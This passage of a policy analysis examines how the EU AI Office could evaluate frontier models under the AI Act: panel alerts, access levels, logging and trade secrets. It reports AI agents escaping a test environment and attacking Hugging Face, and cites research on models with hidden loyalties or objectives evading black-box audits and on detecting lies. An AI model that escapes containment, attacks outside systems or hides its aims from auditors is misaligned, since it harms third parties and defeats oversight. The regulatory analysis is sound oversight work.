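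A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave one answer in October. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would explain why the Office asked whether the incidents had affected the EU. The argument for applying the Act would be much weaker if they had affected only organisations elsewhere.

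If the companies instead failed to assess risks properly during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, a company could have broken its duties before any agent escaped, and the victims' location would matter less. The official's answer is easier to reconcile with the research exemption. But it oddly implies that if two companies ran equally careless tests, only the one whose agents happened to reach a European target would fall under the Act.

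The dispute matters more for a fine than for an evaluation, because a fine would punish a company for what it did in its lab last summer. To evaluate a model's current risks under ground (b), the Office does not need to settle whether the Act covered an earlier test of the model, if the model is now on sale in the EU.

### Could the answers justify an evaluation?

Ground (a) requires the answers to be insufficient, and the published evidence does not yet show that they are. Euronews reported that the Office had found documents insufficient, but the companies had volunteered those documents, so they probably do not count. When Virkkunen said the Commission lacked a full picture, the replies to the second request were still two weeks away.

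The condition would be easier to meet if the replies had gaps. If OpenAI wrote that it had retrained its agents and that they no longer attack systems outside a test, but supplied only a summary of its results, the Office could ask for the full results or argue that only an independent test would settle the matter. The Office would have a weaker case for testing if its only complaint were that a company had miscounted its incidents, since running the model again would not correct the count.

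Ground (b) looks more promising for the Office because it does not depend on the quality of the answers. The most advanced models of OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly in the systemic-risk class, and the summer's incidents involved two of the Commission's examples of systemic risk, cyberattacks and loss of control. So the Office could probably justify testing a released model from either company now.

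The internal Anthropic model would be harder to reach, unless it comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market.

The Office must consult the AI Board before it tests a model. The Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the meeting does not mention a planned evaluation. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027, so the Office would probably have to consult the members between meetings if it wanted to test a model sooner.

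A company could still object that an evaluation is disproportionate while the Commission is reading replies it received only in late November. This objection would weaken with time or if another incident occurred.

### What would a test add?

Some of the information the Office wants is in the companies' records, and testing a model would not reveal it. The Office also wants to know how models behave, which it can learn from a company's documents only if the company has tested its model well.

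| Question | What documents could show | What a test could add |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there, and whom did they affect? | Logs and incident reports, if the company noticed | Almost nothing |
| Why did containment fail? | Configuration records and the company's own investigation | Little, unless the Office rebuilds the original environment |
| Would the current model attack outside systems if it could? | The company's test results | An independent measurement |
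| Do the new safeguards work? | A description and internal test results | Whether they stop or detect an attempt |
| Are newer models harder to monitor? | The company's research and monitoring data | Whether an outside evaluator can reconstruct what a model did |

A test would probably be more informative in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents got past barriers that should have contained them, so it makes sense to test whether later models would try something similar. In Anthropic's case, a contractor had left the environment connected to the internet. Testing Claude could show whether it notices that its targets are real and stops, but not whether the contractor has become more careful.

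Scale is another difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together. If the Office ran ten agents for an afternoon and none misbehaved, it would learn little about what a thousand might do over several days. A larger test would cost much more. It would also carry some of the risk the Office wants to investigate, because the original incidents happened during tests of the same abilities.

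Finding that a model readily attacked systems outside its task, even in a small test, would be much stronger evidence than a clean result. It would contradict a company's claim to have fixed the problem, and the company could not easily dismiss it as a rare accident.

### How quickly should the Office escalate?

Before the new powers took effect, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, had called for their early use. It was one of the organisations behind a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve" and to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. Cyber risks were one possible starting point. She also warned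 against neglecting biological risks or loss of control because no visible "warning shot" had occurred, though by the end of July two companies had disclosed something close to one.

In November, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) went further in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

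The need to verify companies' claims is the better argument for using Article 92. Virkkunen's own statement that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing suggests that even an honest answer may be wrong. This argument also doesn't depend on predicting how companies will react to early enforcement. The first months may well influence their behavior, as Touzet says, but so would a poorly prepared test that a court later annulled.

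The Commission has so far proceeded gradually. An official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information, though investigations are possible.

This approach has some merit. Both companies briefed Brussels in July, before the Office had the power to make them answer. OpenAI also voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic was slower to give access to its Mythos model, and a Commission spokesperson said that once the Office had its powers, it would make sure to get access "if needed". Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Agence Europe reported. Companies may cooperate partly because they know the Office can compel them, so dialogue and formal powers can work together.

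Developers have argued for a softer approach. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cyber risks and prevent a race to the bottom. The companies know their models best, but Virkkunen said in Dublin that competition was pushing them to spend too little time and money on testing. If she is right, an industry standard without outside checks would be under the same pressure.

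The US government objects less to the order of the steps than to the EU regulating American companies so strictly. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September that Washington would not accept regulation that kept American companies from overtaking China, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. The EU also wants American support for global AI rules, which gives it a reason to avoid a confrontation.

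An evaluation might cause less friction than a fine, since it imposes no penalty and could clear a company of suspicion. But it would require an American company to give a foreign regulator access to one of its most valuable models, and the US government might object to that just as strongly.

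## How can independent experts set an evaluation in motion?

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include testing the model, or to close the alert without acting. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. By 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that the panel had sent an alert.

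### What an alert must contain

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground covers, for example, a model that its provider trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission about.

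Suspicion is a low standard, but the risk has to be fairly specific. A report that one particular model can break into software used by many European hospitals would probably be enough, while a general worry that AI could help criminals would not.

The panel has to give reasons for the alert, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. It can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. Article 90 does not require test results, so the panel could base an alert entirely on public reports.

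After an alert, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the AI Board.

### From a suspicion to a decision

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel. An alert would go through these steps:

1. One or more panel members decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time, without the Commission's permission.
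2. They gather evidence and write a draft. If at least three members want a hearing with outsiders, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.
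6. If the Office does act, it first informs the Board. The secretariat, after consulting the chair, then appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads a piece of work) and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

Because an alert needs a majority of all members, missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure may allow voting by silence, where a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. That would make an alert much easier to adopt, though a company might question whether the silence of 31 experts counts as a decision.

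Members also have little financial reason to write an alert on their own initiative. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members would have to write such an alert unpaid, alongside their usual jobs.

The two-week limit is less strict than it looks. It starts when the Office receives a complete alert, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

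The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is odd, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help. The Office would probably explain its decision anyway, since it depends on these experts, but the panel could not require it to.

### What the public would learn

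The secretariat must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, the rules of procedure, and the participants and conclusions of any hearing. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

The list does not mention alerts. Alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks, so an alert is arguably a kind of opinion that the secretariat has to publish. But an alert about a dangerous ability in a commercial model would often fall under one of the exceptions. A provider might therefore hear of an alert only when the Commission asks it for documents. This could make a later test more reliable, because the provider would have less time to prepare. Members who want to keep that advantage have a reason not to hold a hearing first.

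### Has the panel sent one?

The panel has most likely not sent an alert. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, does not mention one, and neither does its report on the panel's meeting of 23 November. This is weak evidence on its own, because the secretariat may not have to publish alerts and every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. But if an alert had led to action, the Office would have had to tell the Board, which represents 27 governments, and the news would probably have leaked.

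Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on alerts from the panel to monitor models during the year before it gained its full powers. Applications to join the panel closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, two months before it gained those powers.

The panel may also have had little need for an alert since then. It contributed questions to the requests the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, which gave it some influence without a vote.

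### Asking for a provider's documents

The panel can also ask the Commission, under Article 91(3), to demand information from a provider. At least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise the request, and only the rapporteur for the task can submit it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the two weeks start only once the request is complete. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send. The Office must also report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests and its own decisions.

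A request for documents needs 11 fewer votes than an alert. But members can start an alert themselves, while the Commission controls who becomes a rapporteur. Three members working on an alert that the Office has not asked for would apparently have to get one of themselves appointed rapporteur before they could request documents for it.

The Office may show the documents only to the rapporteur and up to two contributors, for a limited time, and only after the rapporteur has explained how they will keep the information confidential. An alert still needs votes from 31 members, so at least 28 of those voting for it would not have seen the documents. They would have to rely on their colleagues' summary, which may have to leave out whatever the provider considers a trade secret.

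### The panel's members

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for people with a PhD or equivalent experience in fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of training compute. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), which announced the appointments, also mentions experience in technical auditing and industry. Most members work at universities.

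The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Formally, the panel recommends candidates for both posts and the Commission appoints them.

During their term, members must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule does not exclude former employees of providers. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including the interests of close relatives. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a colleague in their place.

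The rules contain much less on independence from the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become Lead Scientific Adviser, apparently to the Office. The Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. If he holds both positions, he could vote for an alert and then advise the Office on how to respond.

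The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, then its second regular meeting on 23 November. It was the first that members could attend in person. The Office described its first enforcement actions and the areas where it wanted scientific help. Members then discussed what work to begin on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel is therefore still at an early stage, and members would have to divide their time between this work and any alert, even a well-supported one.

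### The argument over national quotas

The Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to the panel, if suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries. The Commission may depart from the national minimum if it would otherwise lack expertise in an important area.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) objected to the national quotas before the Commission had chosen any experts. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament but wrote in a personal capacity, said the member states had pressed for quotas because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exception and look for people who had tested such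 models from outside the companies that make them, including researchers in their 20s and 30s. He thought earlier expert groups had too many generalists.

The regulation's recitals justify the quotas as a way to achieve fair geographical representation. National authorities can also ask the panel for help with their own enforcement, and members who know a country's language and institutions may be more useful to them. The quotas may help politically too, since a government may find it easier to accept an alert about an important company if one of its own nationals took part in the decision.

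Forty-nine members came from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and two Americans. The Commission filled all but one of the places open to people from other countries, so it might well have appointed more of them without the quota.

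The quotas depend on nationality, not on where someone works, so Zenner's concern about small countries turned out to be less serious than it sounded. Mantas Mazeika counts towards Lithuania's total but works at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, as Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* points out. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge.

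This flexibility also weakens the case for quotas, since an Italian who has spent years in England may not know Italy's authorities well. A range of nationalities doesn't guarantee a range of views either. According to the University of Cambridge, the chair and four other members belong, or used to belong, to the same research centre there.

### Alerts about models outside the systemic-risk class

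The panel can send an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but ground (b) of Article 92 covers only models already in the systemic-risk class. If the panel warned about a model outside that class, such as one trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that was unusually good at writing malware, the alert would be valid, but the Office could not test the model on that ground.

An alert alone probably does not allow the Commission to evaluate a model without systemic risk. Article 90 could be read to allow this, because it lets the Commission use "the powers laid down in this Section" after an alert, and the power to evaluate is in the same section. But Article 92 expressly mentions alerts and still limits ground (b) to models with systemic risk, and that limit would mean very little if every alert removed it.

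The panel can probably send alerts about models not yet classified as having systemic risk. It can alert the Office that a model meets the conditions for that class, and this power would be of little use if it covered only models whose status everyone already accepted. A provider might argue that alerts are limited to models in the class, because Article 90 requires the panel to name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk", but that wording looks like careless drafting.

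Designation is the safer solution. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Commission could first request figures on the model's size, training data and users, then compare them with the criteria in Annex XIII. If it designated the model, it could then evaluate it under ground (b). Much of the evidence for designation is in documents, so the Commission would not necessarily need to test the model before designating it.

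Designation has much larger consequences than a test because it brings all the stricter duties. Imposing those duties mainly to get access for a few weeks would be hard to defend as proportionate.

It might also fail for a model that is dangerous in only one respect. The Commission has to find that the model matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, and a small model with one dangerous capability and a few thousand users may not. That would leave the Commission with only requests for documents and ground (a).

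The problem mostly does not arise for a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because the Commission does not need to designate it. An alert could still be useful if the provider had hidden the model's true training compute.

### Reports from outside the panel

The panel has no laboratory of its own, so it would usually base an alert on other people's work. The Office can also act on outside information without waiting for the panel.

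| Source | Legal weight | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Published external evaluation | None of its own, but the panel and the Office can rely on it | How a particular version behaved in a particular test |
| Independent incident investigation | The same | What happened, if the investigators saw the records |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a systemic-risk model must send it to the Office | What the provider noticed and admits |
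| Whistleblower report | Information the Office can follow up, with no duty to test | What is happening inside a company |
| Complaint by a downstream provider | A formal complaint under Article 89(2), with no duty to test | How a model or its documentation fails in a real product |
| General complaint under Article 85 | Does not cover the duties of model providers | Problems with AI systems |

As with the Office's own tests, a published evaluation is much stronger evidence when it finds something dangerous than when it finds nothing. Other researchers can try to repeat a published result.

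A company's report of a serious incident is usually credible about the failure it admits, but it leaves out whatever the company missed. These reports go to the Office, and the regulation does not give the panel automatic access to them. Panel members might have to learn about an incident from a newspaper while the Office holds a confidential report on it.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the channels for whistleblowers and complaints. Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can write to the Office anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An anonymous claim is hard to verify, but it can help the Office decide what to ask for. If an engineer writes that her company ran a biology test in March and left the bad result out of its report, the Commission can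 request the results of that test. The company must hand them over or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

Downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, can complain that the model's provider has breached its duties. They have to give their name, explain why they qualify and set out their reasons, with evidence if they have any. In the invented Velora case, the customer who found faulty Polish summaries would use this channel. Such a complaint alleges a breach, so it most naturally leads to ground (a).

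Ordinary users and independent researchers have no equivalent channel. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, and the other two are for insiders and downstream companies. A researcher who finds something alarming can still write to the Office or to a panel member, since the members' names are public. The panel can use what the researcher sends, and going through the panel may be the best way for an outsider to get a formal decision from the Office.

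### An invented alert, built on public reports

Suppose three panel members drafted an alert about the OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The draft is invented, but the public reports are real. Its central passage might read:

> The panel has reason to suspect that a model now on sale in the EU would break into outside computer systems to complete a task. In July 2026, about 700 agents from the same provider took part in an incident in which agents left a test environment and attacked a real company. Public reports do not show whether the provider's later changes prevent this.

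The members could then check how much of the draft public evidence supports:

| Part of the alert | What public reports provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Point of contact (required) | OpenAI is easy to identify and contact | Nothing |
| Relevant facts (required) | METR's investigation and OpenAI's own account | Some detail, which OpenAI's records could supply |
| Reasons for the alert (required) | A real attack, on a large scale | Proof that the risk remains, which needs access to the model |
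| The model concerned | ECO reports that two OpenAI models produced the agents | Their relation to the models on sale, which OpenAI's documents could show |
| Risk at Union level | OpenAI sells its models throughout the EU | The effect on European organisations, which records could show |
| Current behaviour | Little independent evidence | How often the model attacks, which needs access to the model |
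| New safeguards | Mostly the company's own statements | Whether they work, which needs access to the model and its safeguards |

The panel could fill in all three required parts without testing the model, because it needs only a reason to suspect a risk. It could not establish whether the model on sale today would do the same thing, how often, or whether the safeguards would stop it. The panel should say this in the alert and ask the Office to test these points. If the panel presented them as facts, OpenAI could discredit the whole alert by disproving one of them.

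The fourth row is harder to handle because an alert has to concern a model, not a company's general conduct, and the panel might not be able to say which commercial model is closely related to the two in the test. The panel could first ask the Commission to request the training history under Article 91(3), but that would take at least another vote and probably several weeks.

The draft refers to a model "now on sale" so the panel doesn't have to decide whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this question.

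Even so, this alert would probably change little. The Office already knows about the attack, has sent OpenAI two sets of questions and does not need an alert to test a model in the systemic-risk class. Under the alert, it would have to decide within two weeks what to do, but it could choose to send a third set of questions. The panel could achieve more with an alert about a model the Office has not examined, such as a smaller company's model whose unusual hacking ability has so far been reported only in a specialist paper.

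## What access to a model can the Commission demand?

The Commission can demand almost any access that a test requires, from the interface that customers use to the model's weights and the servers it runs on. Article 92(3) mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". APIs let other software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The implementing regulation of July 2026 lists what the further means may be. Its main limit is that the access must suit the evaluation's objectives. The Commission has not yet announced an evaluation, so there is no public example of how much access it would ask for.

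### What an access decision contains

The Commission requests access through a formal decision, which under Article 92(4) must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Under Article 2 of the Commission's implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, so a demand for "full access" alone would not be enough. In the invented Corvane case, about a model that can take over water utilities' software, the Commission might request API access to the version now on sale and to the same version without its filters.

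The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (how much work the model does in a given time). For example, if the Office wanted to run 10,000 test conversations and Corvane limited each account to 50 an hour, the test would take more than eight days. At 2,000 an hour, it would take five hours.

Providers must also ensure the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". An automatic system that blocks an account after a few questions about malware would clearly break this rule. The word "other" suggests that contract terms, such as a ban on keeping transcripts, count too.

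Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such protection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms of the only external investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI would probably break the rule on constraints if it offered the Commission the same terms in response to an access decision.

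The provider must give access "without undue delay" and within the decision's time limit. The regulation does not specify how many days are reasonable or how long the access must last. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave outside evaluators only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Commission could avoid such short access by writing a longer period into the conditions.

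A provider can ask the EU courts to annul an access decision, but normally has to comply while the case is pending unless a judge suspends the decision. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained in March that providers would have no way to contest the terms before complying, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

### From the public interface to employee-level access

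Researchers usually divide access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and see the answers. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access, all of them. Most outside evaluators currently get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the provider's cooperation for deeper access. Under Article 92, however, the Commission can require that cooperation.

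The regulation does not use these terms. It names some kinds of access, while others appear only in the research literature:

| Access | Named in the regulation? | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| API to the public version | Yes, as API access | What customers can get the model to do | Abilities behind filters and refusals |
| Version without safety filters or refusals | No | Abilities the safeguards conceal | How well the safeguards work |
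| Visible reasoning | No | Whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a disguised refusal | Anything the model does not write down |
| Output probabilities | No | How close the model came to giving another answer | Why it preferred the one it gave |
| Fine-tuning | No | Abilities that a little extra training brings out | How the model behaves without that training |
| Source code | Yes | How the provider's software trains the model or filters requests | Most of what the model has learned |
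| Weights | Yes | Internal signals, and how the model behaves after changes | Training data, and filters outside the model |
| Hosting infrastructure | Yes | Which version and filters customers get, and how secure they are | What the model can do |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Yes | What happens inside during a task, and what a change does | What many of the internal signals mean |
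| Employee-level access | Yes | How internal versions and tools work | Whatever the employees cannot see |

The regulation also mentions "internal access" without defining it. The list only gives examples, so the Commission can presumably demand kinds of access it does not name, if the evaluation requires them. Refusing such access would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on constraints. For example, a company could hardly deny that its safety filter impedes a test of the model's knowledge.

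For many risks, the Office would need versions of the model with and without safeguards. It can use the public version to test whether a determined user can get around refusals, and the version without safeguards to test how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

Output probabilities can save a tester a lot of work. A model that answers a multiple-choice question wrongly may have given the right answer a probability of 45%, and a tester who sees this figure need not ask the question hundreds of times. But the probabilities can also reveal commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use them to work out a model's size and other details of its design.

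Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples, is a strong way to bring out a model's hidden abilities. However, the examples may have taught the model something new instead. Evaluators could test for this by giving a weaker model the same training and seeing whether it improves just as much.

Source code is the only deeper kind of access that Article 92 names, but it would probably be one of the less useful. A model's abilities are in its weights, and nobody can work them out by reading the training code. Source code would be more helpful if the Office wanted to know how a provider filters requests or decides which version of a model answers them.

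The regulation does not define the "system state" that testers may inspect and modify. The term could cover the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, or the notes an AI agent keeps during a long task. A tester could edit those notes partway through the task, for example by deleting a rule against visiting a certain website, and see whether the agent still avoids the site.

Employee-level access covers only the model. Embedded evaluators get more, since they can also talk to staff and read internal documents. The Commission would have to request most documents under Article 91. Employee-level access also varies between companies. AI & Partners called it an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", because a company that gave its staff little access would also have to give the Commission less access. The final text partly solves this by stating that access is "not limited to"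 what employees have.

### Do testers find more with deeper access?

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

In one experiment, the auditor had to judge whether replies from four open-weight language models were lies. The researchers scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some auditors could see a hidden layer, one of the stages of calculation between the prompt and the answer:

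| What the auditor could see | Transcripts available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

A little internal access therefore improved scores more than having 30 times as much data did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But when auditors with full access faced kinds of lies they had not seen in training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

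A second experiment, more directly relevant to a regulator, used 1,500 small models to test whether an auditor could detect when a developer secretly replaced a model's real answer to a query with its answer to a different one. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Its score rose by roughly 0.2 when it could also see the models' raw scores and all their hidden layers. A provider could similarly send the Office's prompts to a safer version than the one its customers use, and the Office might not notice from the answers alone.

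Deeper access helped much less in the third experiment, where the auditor estimated how differently each of 1,650 small models treated two groups of people. More queries typically reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Similarly, for a problem like Velora's faulty Polish summaries, the Office would probably learn more from testing the model on another thousand medical letters than from examining its weights.

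These numbers may not carry over to a real evaluation. The models in the second and third experiments were tiny, with five inputs each. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the auditors on lies that the models had been told to tell, and on examples already labelled as lies or honest answers. The Office may have no such examples for a new kind of risk.

Other research suggests that black-box testing is particularly weak against hidden aims. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques never detected a secret loyalty that researchers had trained into several models, unless the testers knew whom the models served. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. The first team may have succeeded because of the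 training data, which the regulation's list does not mention.

The Commission should therefore choose the level of access based on the question it needs to answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, grey-box access for models with significantly greater capabilities, and white-box access for very large jumps in capability or when a release depends on the result. Their suggestions are for external evaluations under the Code of Practice, but the Commission could use similar reasoning to argue that a request is appropriate.

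### Why switch off the logs?

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record its access, but only "to the extent necessary" to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Providers normally log what users do, and a provider that could read the test prompts might train the model to do well on them or change how the model behaves during the test. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, supported the clause for this reason in Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Disabling the logs would hide what the testers are looking for, though the provider would still know about the evaluation because it has received a decision about it.

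Providers have good reason to keep their logs, which help them notice when someone is stealing a model or using it for crime. A tester's account may be more dangerous than a customer's, because it might give access to a model that refuses no requests. If a criminal stole a tester's password and asked for malware, the request would look much like part of the test, and without logs the provider might never learn of the theft.

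CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, argued in its response to the draft that the clause conflicts with the duty under Article 55 to protect models with systemic risk against intruders. It also warned that disabling logs could break data protection, cybersecurity or financial rules. The conflict with Article 55 is probably less serious than CCIA Europe suggests, because the Commission would have trouble fining a provider for obeying its own decision. However, protection from fines would not prevent someone from stealing the model.

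The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) makes the separate objection that inspectors normally keep a record of their access, and that without one the Commission may struggle to prove what it did if it later takes measures against the provider. The Office can and should avoid this by keeping its own records, though a court might trust a log more if neither side could have altered it.

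Some compromises would protect both sides. The provider could record who connects to the model and how much data leaves its servers, but not what the testers ask. It could also encrypt the full log so that nobody can open it without the Commission's consent. The words "to the extent necessary" support such solutions over turning logging off completely, at least when they protect the test equally well.

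In practice, the Office also cannot easily check that a provider has turned off every log on its own servers without inspecting those servers too.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Comparing the comments with the final text shows which commenters got what they asked for, but not whether their comments caused the changes.

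| Who asked | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe | Prefer API access, with model access only as a last resort | No such order |
| CCIA Europe | Delete the logging clause | Kept, with slightly milder wording |
| CCIA Europe | Add stronger rules on information security | Partly: the Act's cybersecurity duty expressly applies to outside experts |
| AI & Partners | Replace employee-level access with what is "necessary and proportionate" | Employee-level access kept, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
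| Actuarial Association of Europe | Preserve an audit trail | No such requirement |
| FLI | Keep the broad access and the logging clause | Kept |
| FLI | Name versions with and without safeguards | Not named, but the open list could cover them |
| FLI | Provide for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk | No rule on duration |

The draft would have let the Commission make providers "disable and remove" logging, while the final text only lets it make them "disable" logging. This is a small concession, since providers can switch logging back on after the test without rebuilding it. Providers also have a clearer deadline. The draft required access "in a timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, while the final text refers to the time limit in the decision.

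Most of the other changes to the rules on access favour the Commission. CCIA Europe had complained that the list of access types seemed open-ended, and the new words "not limited to" largely confirm that it is. The minimum technical requirements and the ban on constraints also appear to be new, since neither PPC Land nor Digital Watch mentions them in describing the draft. Providers did somewhat better on procedure. They get at least 21 days, up from 14, to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, although CCIA Europe had wanted four weeks.

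The refusal to make model access a last resort matters less than it seems, because Article 92's conditions and the principle of proportionality already set similar limits.

### Keeping a provider's secrets

Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and use their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. The same duties apply to outside experts who test a model for the Commission.

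"Strictly necessary", the standard in Article 78(2) of the Act, is tougher than "appropriate", the word in the implementing regulation, and an implementing regulation cannot override the Act. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission may not demand weights if API access would be enough. The Commission might reply that Article 78(2) fits access to a model poorly, because it refers to "data" and to the risks of "AI systems". The provider probably has the better argument, at least about anything the Commission takes away, because testers who copy weights are plainly collecting data.

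The implementing regulation has its own rules on business secrets, but they cover information the Commission obtains for proceedings that may lead to a fine. If the Office tests a model before the Commission opens such proceedings, the provider has to rely mainly on Article 78 to keep its secrets confidential.

Weights need the most protection. They are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters or knowledge. The provider cannot get a stolen copy back. If the Office moved the weights to its own computers, it would become a target for hackers and foreign intelligence services, and a leak might cause the harm the evaluation was meant to prevent.

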